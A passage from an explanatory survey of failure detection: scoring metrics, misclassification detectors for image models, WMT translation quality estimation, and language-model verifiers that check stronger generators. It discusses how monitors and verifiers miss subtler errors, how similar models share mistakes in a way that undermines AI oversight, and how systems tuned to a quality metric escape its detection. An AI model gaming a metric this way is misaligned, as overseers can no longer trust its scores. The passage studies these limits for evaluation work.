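In a hypothetical example, a detector ranks ten pictures from most to least trustworthy and gives them the same scores for two classifiers. Classifier A mislabels only the sixth picture, while classifier B mislabels the sixth, ninth and tenth. For A, five of the nine correct pictures rank above the error, so the AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56. For B, five of the seven correct pictures rank above the first error and all seven rank above the other two, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90. The detector looks much better with B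 only because B makes two more errors that are easy to spot.

A *risk-coverage curve* takes the extra errors into account. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps after discarding the least trustworthy, and risk is the share of errors among those it keeps:

| Answers kept | Risk with classifier A | Risk with classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 17% | 17% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
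| 9 | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |

The area under the curve is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is 0.065 for A and 0.096 for B, so it correctly ranks A as better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this area as the main score for failure detection because it depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the detector ranks them.

For the same reason, the area can't show whether the detector has become better or worse. One variant subtracts the lowest area possible at the classifier's accuracy. In the example this leaves 0.055 for A and 0.031 for B, so B looks better again. Another option is to test the detector only on pictures that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Its AUROC is then 5/7, or 0.71, with either classifier, which correctly shows that the detector hasn't changed. But this test leaves out errors that only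 one classifier makes, which may be the ones that matter most.

### How the top probability compares

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case in which AUROC and risk-coverage area rank two methods in opposite order. The case compares ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the resulting probabilities. ConfidNet ranked its classifier's errors better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875. But averaging also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, and the system with dropout let fewer errors through on average, with a risk-coverage area of 0.067 against 0.073.

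They compared a dozen confidence scores on six collections of images, including versions with blurred or otherwise corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat the classifier's highest class probability across the whole range. ConfidNet did better on CAMELYON, a collection of medical images, where it halved the risk-coverage area from 0.010 to 0.005. It did worse on iWildCam, a collection of wild animal photographs, where it more than doubled the area from 0.062 to 0.143. Specialised methods were best at spotting entirely new kinds of image, but they lost this advantage when the changes were less drastic.

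A more accurate classifier doesn't always come with a weaker error detector. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced a small convolutional network with a pretrained ViT, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.3% to 98.8%, and the AUROC of the top probability rose slightly, from 0.937 to 0.949. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.7% but the AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.902. The risk-coverage area improved on both datasets. The top probability has an advantage over a separate detector because the classifier produces it, so any improvement in the classifier can carry over.

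Jaeger and colleagues found that high accuracy can weaken the top probability as an error detector through rounding, regardless of how hard the errors are. An accurate classifier often gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the detector can no longer rank those answers. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the ViT's answers at the standard 32-bit precision, and the AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 at 64-bit precision. The convolutional network scored 0.937 at either precision. The ViT was the better classifier, and its errors were slightly easier to detect than the convolutional network's without the rounding, though they appeared much harder to detect at the standard setting.

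### Failure prediction for vision-language models

These experiments used classifiers trained on the labels of a particular collection. More recent work often studies vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes and so don't need labelled examples of them. This should ease the shortage of errors, because the model can't have memorised the labels researchers test it on.

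In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for such models. It uses the picture, the description the model chose and the competing descriptions, which helps with mistakes such as calling an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky. They report that it consistently beat the top probability, which other leading methods struggled to do. But they note that the top probability remains a strong competitor when the model is accurate enough and gets worse when accuracy is low. Unlike in ConfidNet's results, learning directly from right-or-wrong labels worked better than predicting the model's loss, a target closely related to the true class probability. A plausible reason is that their detector had more errors to learn from.

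Lafon and colleagues still give errors extra weight, which they recalculate for each batch of training pictures:

weight of an error = log(1 + correct answers / wrong answers)

This weight grows slowly, from about 2.3 when the model is 90% accurate to 4.6 when it is 99% accurate. At 99% accuracy there are 99 correct answers for each error, so errors make up only about 4% of the total weight. Training that balances the two groups would give each error a weight of 99. A later section covers this approach for self-verifiers.

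Other researchers supplement the model's naturally occurring errors. In *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) generate artificial examples during training and push the class descriptions away from them, to make the model less confident when it is wrong. *FailSAE* (2026) combines training photographs that the model misclassifies with errors on unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated images. The added errors give a detector more failures to learn from even when the model is highly accurate on ordinary photographs, but a detector that recognises manipulated images may still miss the remaining mistakes on ordinary ones.

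## Detecting translation errors before and after translation improved

An image classifier and its failure predictor often change together, which makes it hard to tell why detection got better or worse. Machine translation allows a clearer comparison. In 2018, researchers used an older system and a much better one to translate the same pool of English texts into German, and teams then built detectors for both systems' errors.

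*Quality estimation* means judging a machine translation without a human translation, called a reference, to compare it with. A publisher can use it to decide which sentences to print as they stand and which to send to an editor. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, has run quality estimation competitions since 2012.

### Scoring sentences and words

For the 2018 competition, professional translators corrected machine translations. The sentence-level task is to predict how much of each sentence they changed. This is measured by *HTER*, the human translation error rate, which is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's sentence into the corrected one, divided by the sentence's length. Three changed words in a sentence of 20 give an HTER of 0.15. The organisers rank detectors by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual HTER, which is 1 if the two rise together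 in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The word-level task is to label every word OK or BAD. A word is BAD if the translator deleted or replaced it. For each label, the F1 score combines precision and catch rate into one number:

F1-BAD = 2 × BAD words caught / (2 × BAD words caught + mistakes)

F1-OK = 2 × OK words passed / (2 × OK words passed + mistakes)

Mistakes are missed BAD words plus false alarms, so they are the same in both formulas.

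WMT at first ranked word-level detectors by F1-BAD alone. Logacheva, Lukasik and Specia (2016), in *Metrics for Evaluation of Word-Level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, showed that this favours detectors that label too many words BAD. If 30% of words are BAD, a detector that labels every word BAD scores 0.46. When they ranked this all-BAD labelling among 17 real entries from 2015, it beat four of them.

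Averaging the F1 scores for OK and BAD words, weighted by how common each label is, has the opposite fault once most words are correct, because labelling everything OK scores well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 words are BAD. A detector that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 60 other words gets a weighted average of 0.90, while labelling everything OK gets 0.85. Logacheva and colleagues therefore proposed multiplying the two F1 scores. The product is 0.51 for the detector and zero for labelling every word OK or every word BAD. WMT adopted it as its main word-level score.

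### One pool of texts, two translation systems

Specia, Blain and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, started from 30,000 English sentences about information technology. A statistical system, which assembles translations from phrases seen in earlier ones, and a newer neural network each translated the sentences into German. The organisers then removed most of the translations that editors had left unchanged, because too many good translations had caused trouble in earlier years. This removed about 3% of the statistical translations and 48% of the neural ones.

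| English-German | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 26,273 | 13,442 |
| Average HTER in training data | 0.253 | 0.154 |
| Best sentence-level correlation | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Best word-level F1 product | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| F1-BAD of that detector | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| F1-OK of that detector | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The averages understate the improvement, since they leave out most of the perfect translations. Counting the removed sentences as needing no edits gives an HTER of about 0.25 for the statistical system and 0.08 for the neural one, so the neural system's output needed roughly two-thirds less editing.

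Every word-level detector that competed on both sets scored lower on the neural one, and the organisers' baseline fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.18. The sentence-level results are more mixed. The best detectors' scores fell the most, but several weaker detectors ranked the neural sentences by quality slightly more accurately than the statistical ones. For example, the baseline's rank correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

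### Why the scores fell

Some of the word-level drop is the base-rate effect, which lowers F1-BAD through precision. To estimate how much this explains, suppose that 20% of the words were BAD in the statistical translations and 12% in the neural ones, roughly in proportion to the editing they needed. The published F1 scores then determine the other rates:

| | Statistical | Same detector, fewer BAD words | Neural |
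|---|---|---|---|
| BAD words (assumed) | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Catch rate | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| F1-BAD | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| F1-OK | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Rarer errors alone would lower F1-BAD from 0.68 to 0.60, about two-fifths of the observed drop, and raise F1-OK to 0.94. F1-OK instead slipped to 0.91, so the small change in that score understates the detector's decline. The exact catch and false-alarm rates depend on the assumed shares, but other shares in the same proportion also give the neural translations a lower catch rate and a higher false-alarm rate.

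The filtering also hides most of the drop in precision that a publisher would have seen as errors became rarer. On these assumptions, the detector's precision on the neural test set is about 40%. Restoring the unedited sentences would halve the share of BAD words and lower precision to 24%, assuming the same catch and false-alarm rates.

At the sentence level, Specia and colleagues suggest that the correlation may have fallen because the two sets had different distributions of HTER. If all translations are nearly equally good, even small prediction errors spoil a correlation. For a well-calibrated predictor,

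typical error = spread of HTER × √(1 − correlation²)

where both the error and the spread are standard deviations. The best detector on the statistical data had a typical error of 0.14, which implies a spread of about 0.21. Fonseca, Yankovskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Tasks on Quality Estimation*, give the spread of the neural test set as 0.19. That small narrowing would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.68. But the typical error itself grew to 0.17, so the predictions got worse even though there was less editing to predict.

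The organisers also suggest the smaller training set as a cause. The neural set had half as many sentences and, on the assumed shares, only about a third as many BAD words. Results from one entry, uMQE, support this explanation. uMQE needs no training data because it measures only word overlap with the source and how fluent the translation is. Its rank correlation was 0.38 on the statistical translations and 0.40 on the neural ones. If the neural errors were much harder to detect, its correlation would probably have fallen too, although such a crude detector may have had little accuracy to lose.

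Training set size can't be the whole explanation, though. The best detector for English-Latvian neural translations was trained on 12,936 sentences, fewer than the German neural set had, and reached a correlation of 0.68. In 2019 Fonseca and colleagues reused the German neural data with the same number of sentences. Detectors built on BERT and similar language models, which had been pre-trained on text in both languages, raised the best correlation from 0.51 to 0.57, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

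The errors probably changed too. Neural systems tend to write fluently, so a mistranslated word may fit its sentence perfectly and be detectable only by comparison with the source. Specia and colleagues list a change in the type of errors as a possible cause but don't measure it. Training the winning detectors on a random half of the statistical translations would have shown how much of the drop was due to the amount of data. The base-rate effect accounts for part of the word-level drop, and the rest comes from some mixture of fewer training examples and errors that are harder to detect.

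### English-Latvian, where the scores rose

The English-Latvian results fit the same pattern, because the neural system made more errors than the statistical one and its errors were detected better. Its average HTER was 0.278, against 0.215 for the statistical system, and the filter for unedited sentences removed 26% of its translations, compared with 35% of the statistical system's. The best sentence-level correlation rose from 0.62 with the statistical system to 0.68 with the neural one, and the best word-level product rose from 0.36 to 0.43.

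The detectors didn't really get better, either. The best one's typical error rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17. The quality of the neural translations varied more, which more than explains the higher correlation. Word-level detection showed a similar pattern. The share of words a detector labels correctly can be calculated from its two F1 scores, because both reflect the same mistakes. For SHEF-PT, the best official entry on the statistical set, this share fell from about 79% to 73% while the product of its F1 scores rose from 0.36 to 0.42.

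In both language pairs, the scores rose where errors became more common and fell where they became rarer. Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are some evidence against the idea that neural translation itself lowers the scores.

Specia and colleagues concluded, more reassuringly, that quality estimation seems "robust to different types of translation", because the detectors ranked in much the same order on both sets. A stable ranking helps someone choose a detector, but it doesn't show whether that detector still works well enough. For German, the top-ranked detector had become much weaker.

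### Near-perfect translations in 2025

By 2025 language models were doing much of the translating, and WMT had to pick difficult source texts to keep the competition informative. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the languages with the most training text still tended to have the most near-perfect translations. For most language pairs, two people independently marked the errors in each translation, so the second person can be scored as if they were a detector.

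The task was to mark the exact characters that are wrong. The table gives F1 against the first annotator's marks:

| English into | Best detector | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35% | 93% |
| Ukrainian | 9% | 37% |
| Czech | 11% | 18% |
| Chinese | 9% | 12% |
| Japanese | 10% | 12% |

Translations into Maasai were often wrong from beginning to end, so there were many errors to find and little to dispute. In Chinese and Japanese the detectors scored very low, but so did the second annotator. A detector that marked exactly what a careful professional would mark could hardly score above 12%. Errors exist in these translations, but test cases are still lacking because people don't agree on what the errors are. Averaging F1 segment by segment makes the disagreement look milder, with 64% for the second annotator and 45% for the best detector in Japanese, presumably because segments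 in which neither person marks anything count as full agreement.

Even catastrophic translations were hard to pick out when they were rare. Lavie and colleagues also tested how well a second annotator and the detectors could identify these translations, defined as those the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They were very common in Egyptian Arabic, because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead. There the second annotator reached an F1 of 98% and the best detectors 84%, but a control program given only the English source, without the translation, already reached 76%. In Russian, where catastrophic translations were rare, the second annotator and the control program both scored 13%, and the best detectors 16%.

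A detector may also miss a good system's errors because some developers train their translation systems to score well on an automatic quality metric, which removes the errors that the metric can detect. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric agreed with human annotators about which systems were better, with and without the systems likely to have been tuned this way. Leaving those systems out raised the agreement of COMET22, a popular target for tuning, from 0.71 to 0.77. For GPT-4.1, a general language model that few developers would have tuned against, agreement stayed at about 0.85. The contrast suggests that COMET22 was worse specifically at judging systems tuned to score well on it.

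False alarms do more damage when software acts on them. In a third task, programs tried to correct translations into six languages, and Lavie and colleagues rated the results with an automatic quality score. One program, which used a language model instructed to correct only errors, improved translations into Icelandic but made those into the other five languages slightly worse. Gains were generally smaller when the original translations were better. Another program improved translations into all six languages, so the harm is avoidable, but its average gain on this score was small.

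### Picking out the error-free translations

WMT26 (2026) introduced a task in which the detector must decide whether a whole segment, usually several sentences long, is free of errors and can be released without human editing. A segment counts as error-free if annotators give it at least 85 points out of 100 and mark no errors.

The organisers expected one of the two labels to be much more common than the other, so they chose the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) as the main score. With failures as the positive class it is

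MCC = (failures caught × sound cases passed − failures missed × false alarms) / √(failures × sound cases × flagged cases × unflagged cases)

It runs from −1, when every label is wrong, to +1, when every label is right. Swapping the two classes leaves it unchanged. If a detector gives every case the same label, the denominator is zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, also follows this convention. One of the WMT26 baselines, for example, labels every segment as faulty.

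Ten years earlier, Logacheva and colleagues had rejected the same score, MCC, for word-level detection. They made up a labelling that flags only 2% of words, is right about 90% of those, and catches 10% of the errors. It scored higher on MCC than 15 of the 17 real entries, which they thought far too generous. But Fonseca and colleagues found that MCC and the F1 product ranked the 2019 entries almost identically, and they recommended MCC for future competitions. Whether the made-up labelling deserves its high rank depends on the use. It might suit an editor who wants a few reliable warnings, but a publisher who prints whatever the detector passes would print 90% of the errors.

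MCC also doesn't escape the base-rate effect. In terms of catch rate, false-alarm rate and failure rate,

MCC = (c − f) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

where q is the share of cases flagged. The detector from the first section, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound cases, has an MCC of 0.89 when 10% of cases are failures, 0.65 at 1% and 0.27 at 0.1%. The score guards against idle detectors, but it can't be used to compare a detector's skill on a weak translation system with its skill on a strong one.

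A detector's measured performance also depends on its threshold. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, show two detectors with nearly the same ROC curve. One has a slightly higher best MCC, but its MCC drops quickly if the threshold is a little off. For their own entry, they preferred a detector whose MCC stays high over a wide range of thresholds, because WMT26 used a new annotation method and nobody could know in advance what its annotators would count as an error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a simpler rule, in which a language model lists the errors in a segment and the segment is error-free if none remain after the results of three passes are merged.

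Better language models have also improved detectors. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the WMT26 results for a related task, predicting a quality score for each segment. The top-ranked entry, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a segment-level correlation of 0.74 with human scores, compared with 0.43 for COMETKiwi22, an older detector that also works without a reference translation.

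Human labels are now also a bottleneck. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 texts, then built an expert-revised standard from those scores. On average, the annotators preferred the same translation as the standard in only 55% of comparisons. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that an error detector trained only on human labels barely beat the baseline, possibly because the labels were inconsistent. Cohere switched to labels from a strong language model, which are more consistent, but the new detector will probably miss the errors that model misses.

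*Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) gives an idea of how well software can separate error-free translations from the rest. It describes a filter that is meant to let a translation skip detailed checking only when it is very likely to be correct. The filter catches 94% of faulty Chinese-English translations and 95% of faulty English-German ones, but its overall accuracy is only 52% and 65%. Together with its reported precision on the translations it passes, these figures imply the following:

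| | Chinese-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| Translations with errors | 33% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 68% | 55% |
| Translations passed | 23% | 29% |
| Errors among those passed | 9% | 7% |
| MCC | 0.28 | 0.43 |

A publisher who printed only what the filter passed would cut the share of faulty Chinese-English translations in print from 33% to 9%, but would have to edit 77% of the texts. Better translation would hardly reduce that work. If only 5% of the translations had errors and the filter kept the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, it would send 70% of them to the editors, who would find an error in about one in fifteen of those.

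## Language-model verifiers facing stronger models

When translation systems improved, several things changed at once, and the published results couldn't fully separate their effects. Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can give the same problems to many models (the *generators*) and have one fixed model (the *verifier*) check all the answers. The verifier sees the problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use these verdicts to filter a model's answers or to choose among several attempts at a problem.

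### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment with 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model served as both generator and verifier. They drew 2,347 mathematics problems (from school word problems to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Every problem has a known answer, so the researchers could tell which solutions were right.

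Each generator answered each problem 64 times, and the share of right answers is its *pass rate*. From each set of 64, the researchers drew eight to check, four right and four wrong where possible. To compare how easy the generators' errors were to catch, they kept only the problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They measured the verifier's catch rate on one randomly drawn wrong answer per generator for each of these problems, and averaged the rate over eight draws.

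In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator.

The base-rate effect can't explain this drop in the catch rate, because it lowers only precision. Strong generators err mostly on hard problems, but the comparison controlled for this by using one wrong answer from every generator on each problem. Nobody retrained the verifier, so a lack of failure examples in training can't be the cause either. The remaining explanation is that stronger generators' errors are harder for the verifier to detect.

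The trend appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly all the verifiers. It also held in mathematics with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and with two other sets of instructions, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first. Two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer of the stronger generators' errors, though their catch rates apparently didn't fall as low.

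The drop from 68% to 17% may still overstate the effect of a generator's strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and verifiers tend to accept more wrong answers from related models, as discussed below. Verifiers from other developers show the same trend, so strength matters too, but the drop for this pair probably reflects both effects.

Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the drop. If the key is wrong and a strong generator is right, the generator's answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed that error. The researchers used several other programs and two language models to recheck answers marked wrong, which helps when a right answer is written in an unusual form but not when the key is mistaken. However, faulty keys are very unlikely to explain the whole drop, because about three-quarters of the kept problems would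 need to have one.

### Mistakes that hang together

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to how the solutions are written. A weak generator's wrong solutions often contradict themselves, while a strong generator tends to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers.

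In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the chance that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the one it had just labeled as giving an odd sum, and got 100%. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer.

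Given the same problem, GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 but made no other mistakes, and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B left out the same case in its own explanation and accepted the answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's solution. So a verifier that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong solution to it. The visible contradiction in Llama's solution seems to have prompted Qwen to work through the cases properly, while GPT-4o's tidier solution did not.

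As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. This seems to happen because a verifier often works out its own answer and compares the two. On one hard probability problem, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5.

A verifier that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the generator is also wrong, both have picked from the same two wrong options, so they agree about half the time and the verifier misses those errors. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on their hardest reasoning problems, and they suggest this explanation.

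### When the mix of errors changes

A detector's catch rate can fall sharply even if it handles each kind of error exactly as well as before. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Of these, 80 are obvious, and the detector catches 90% of them. The other 20 are subtle, and it catches 30%. The model then improves and makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, most of them subtle:

| | Before | After |
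|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 4 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 16 |
| Obvious errors caught | 72 | 3.6 |
| Subtle errors caught | 6 | 4.8 |
| Overall catch rate | 78% | 42% |
| Errors missed | 22 | 11.6 |

The catch rate falls by nearly half, but so does the number of missed errors. The number missed can't rise if an improvement only removes errors, but it can if the improvement also turns obvious errors into subtle ones. Suppose 60 of the 80 obvious errors become correct answers and the other 20 become subtle errors. The model now makes 40 errors instead of 100, all of them subtle, and the detector misses 28, up from 22.

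The prime-number example looks like a change of this second kind, because both generators got the problem wrong but the stronger one's error was harder to see. The mix of obvious and subtle errors can also change drastically. If Qwen2.5-72B caught 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, catch rates of 68% for Llama and 17% for Qwen3-32B would mean that about 73% of Llama's errors were obvious, compared with about 9% of Qwen3-32B's.

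### Whether more wrong answers get through

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's, about 2.6 times the share. Replacing Llama with Qwen3-32B therefore reduces the number of wrong answers accepted only if it cuts the error rate by more than a factor of about 2.6.

Whether it does depends on the problems. Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by average pass rate across all the generators and gave approximate pass rates for Qwen3-32B in some groups. The table combines these pass rates with the catch rates above, which is a reasonable approximation because catch rates showed no clear trend with difficulty.

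| Average pass rate of all models | Qwen3-32B's error rate | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Error rate at which Llama would match this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | about 40% | 33% | 104% |
| 40–50% | about 20% | 17% | 52% |
| 90–100% | close to 0% | close to 0% | close to 0% |

On the hard problems in the top row, at least as many wrong answers get past the verifier with Qwen3-32B as with Llama, and probably more, because Llama's undetected-failure rate would not exceed Qwen3-32B's even if Llama got every problem wrong. In the middle row, the average model errs 50–60% of the time. Llama is one of the weaker models and probably errs more often, so switching to Qwen3-32B should reduce the number of wrong answers that get through. On the easiest problems, there are few errors for the verifier to miss.

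Even on the hard problems, an accepted answer from the stronger generator is more likely to be right. Suppose Llama is right 15% of the time on these problems and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers from either model. About 67% of Llama's accepted answers would then be wrong, compared with 38% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B is the better choice for someone who uses only accepted answers, but it may not be if the goal is to limit how many wrong answers the verifier accepts per question asked.

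### Why checking helps weaker generators more

A verifier can also raise accuracy by discarding the answers it rejects. If a generator's accuracy is *a*, the accuracy of the answers that remain is

a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c))

where c and f are again the verifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The gain is this figure minus *a*. Some invented but plausible numbers show how it changes with the generator:

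| Generator | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 10% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Middling | 50% | 70% | 10% | 75% | 25 points |
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 3% | 92% | 2 points |
| Strong, but with easy errors | 90% | 70% | 3% | 97% | 7 points |

For the very weak generator, the verifier catches most errors but has few right answers to keep and wrongly rejects many of them. The strong generator can gain at most 10 points, and its errors are hard to catch. The last row shows that both limits matter, since if those errors were easier to catch, the gain would be four times as large but still far below the middling generator's.

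Zhou and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4o as the verifier. Except on the hardest problems, filtering helped weak to medium-strength generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, it narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call the gain from filtering the *generation-verification gap*. In their example, three of a model's five answers are right, an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts three answers, two of them right, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. They measured it on school word problems, sampling 128 answers to each. The verifier reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the answers with high scores. The table gives the gain in percentage points for four sizes of the model Qwen-2:

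| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

As a verifier, the largest model raises the smallest model's accuracy by 21.6 points but its own by only 2.3. The smallest verifier lowers the accuracy of the two larger generators because it rejects right answers more readily than wrong ones.

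A generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also report a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. With suitable scoring methods, the relative gap for models checking their own answers grew steadily with the computing power used to train them. This doesn't contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, because in self-checking the verifier improves along with the generator. Larger models presumably made errors that were harder to detect, but they also became good enough at checking to remove a larger share of them.

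Checking helps only if it is easier than answering. On factual questions, where a model either knows the answer or doesn't, even the 72B model gained less than a third of a percentage point from checking itself, although it answered only 41% correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a solution is much easier to check than to find, the same model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. But the smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku, so a solution that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular verifier to check.

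### Models that check their own answers

There is evidence that the relative gap does not keep growing in newer models, which makes it less reassuring. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured how much each verifier helped with its own answers, those of other models in its family (models of different sizes from one series, such as Llama 3), and those of models from other families. Self-checking helped least, and models that were better at solving problems gained no more from it than weaker ones.

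Song and colleagues studied only base models, which have been trained only to continue text. Lu and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 series, and found almost no gain from self-checking. These models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

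This fits the idea that the remaining errors are harder to detect. Say a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and notices and corrects half of them as it works. It has already missed the other ten, so a second check by the same model will probably find far fewer than half of them. The model has become more accurate, but its separate self-check looks worse because much of the checking happened earlier. A comparison of the same Qwen models before and after reasoning training supports this. Training made them better at solving problems, by 35 points on average for Qwen3, but they accepted more wrong answers when checking their own work.

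In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain found a large gap between answering and self-checking in more recent models. The test used 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini gave eight answers to each problem and then selected one as the best. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model selected a right answer on only 36 (41.9%).

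Self-selection recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single sample, which implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Because the stronger of the two generators had the larger absolute gap, Jain concludes that the gap widens with ability. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the absolute gap also depends on how often a model finds a right answer at all.

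Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, didn't fix this either, because the eight answers to these problems varied so much. Jain argues that a model which learns from its own verdicts will eventually reach this limit, and recommends external checks such as formal proofs. Song and colleagues saw something similar when they repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted. Accuracy improved at first, but the gain from self-checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

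### Errors that verifiers share with generators

A second model can catch errors the first has missed, as long as it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself, rejects any answer that differs from its own, and is wrong on 10% of all problems. It misses an error only when it reaches the same wrong answer. If its errors are independent of the generator's, and the two answers match in a third of the cases where both are wrong, it misses about 3% of the generator's errors. But if both models tend to fail on the same problems, the verifier might be wrong on 60% of the problems the generator gets wrong and give the same wrong answer on half of those. It would then miss 30% of the generator's errors, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

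Lu and colleagues measured how similar the written solutions of 12 models were, comparing 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. Verifiers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Among pairs from different families, the gain from checking also fell as similarity rose.

The lower catch rates of similar generator-verifier pairs may partly reflect the generator's strength. Two accurate models often write similar solutions because both are right, and accurate generators make errors that are hard for any verifier to catch. Similar pairs could therefore have lower catch rates even if the models shared no mistakes.

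Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by comparing how often they agree, including on the same wrong answers, with how often models of their accuracy would agree by chance. They found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, choosing a verifier from another developer will help less than it does now.

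Combining verifiers also helps less when they miss the same errors. Suppose two verifiers each catch 40% of errors, and an answer is accepted only if both approve it. Together they catch 64% of errors if their misses are independent, but still only 40% if they miss exactly the same ones.

The overlap in errors isn't complete, even within one model. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 7B judge the same answers by the probability it gave to the word "correct", by a reasoned yes-or-no verdict and by a reasoned score. The correlations between these judgements were only 0.18 to 0.39, and keeping only answers that passed several checks usually improved accuracy. This suggests that different instructions can expose different errors. But the researchers took only one verdict per answer with each method, so random variation must explain part of the low correlation. Combining verdicts would help to average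 out that variation even if both methods tended to miss the same errors.

### Stronger verifiers

In the experiments of Song and colleagues, using a stronger verifier helped much less when the generator was also strong. Replacing the 7B verifier with the 72B one added 16.5 points to the gain for the smallest generator, 3.3 points for the 7B generator and 1.2 points for the 72B generator. Part of the decline occurs because stronger generators have less room to improve.

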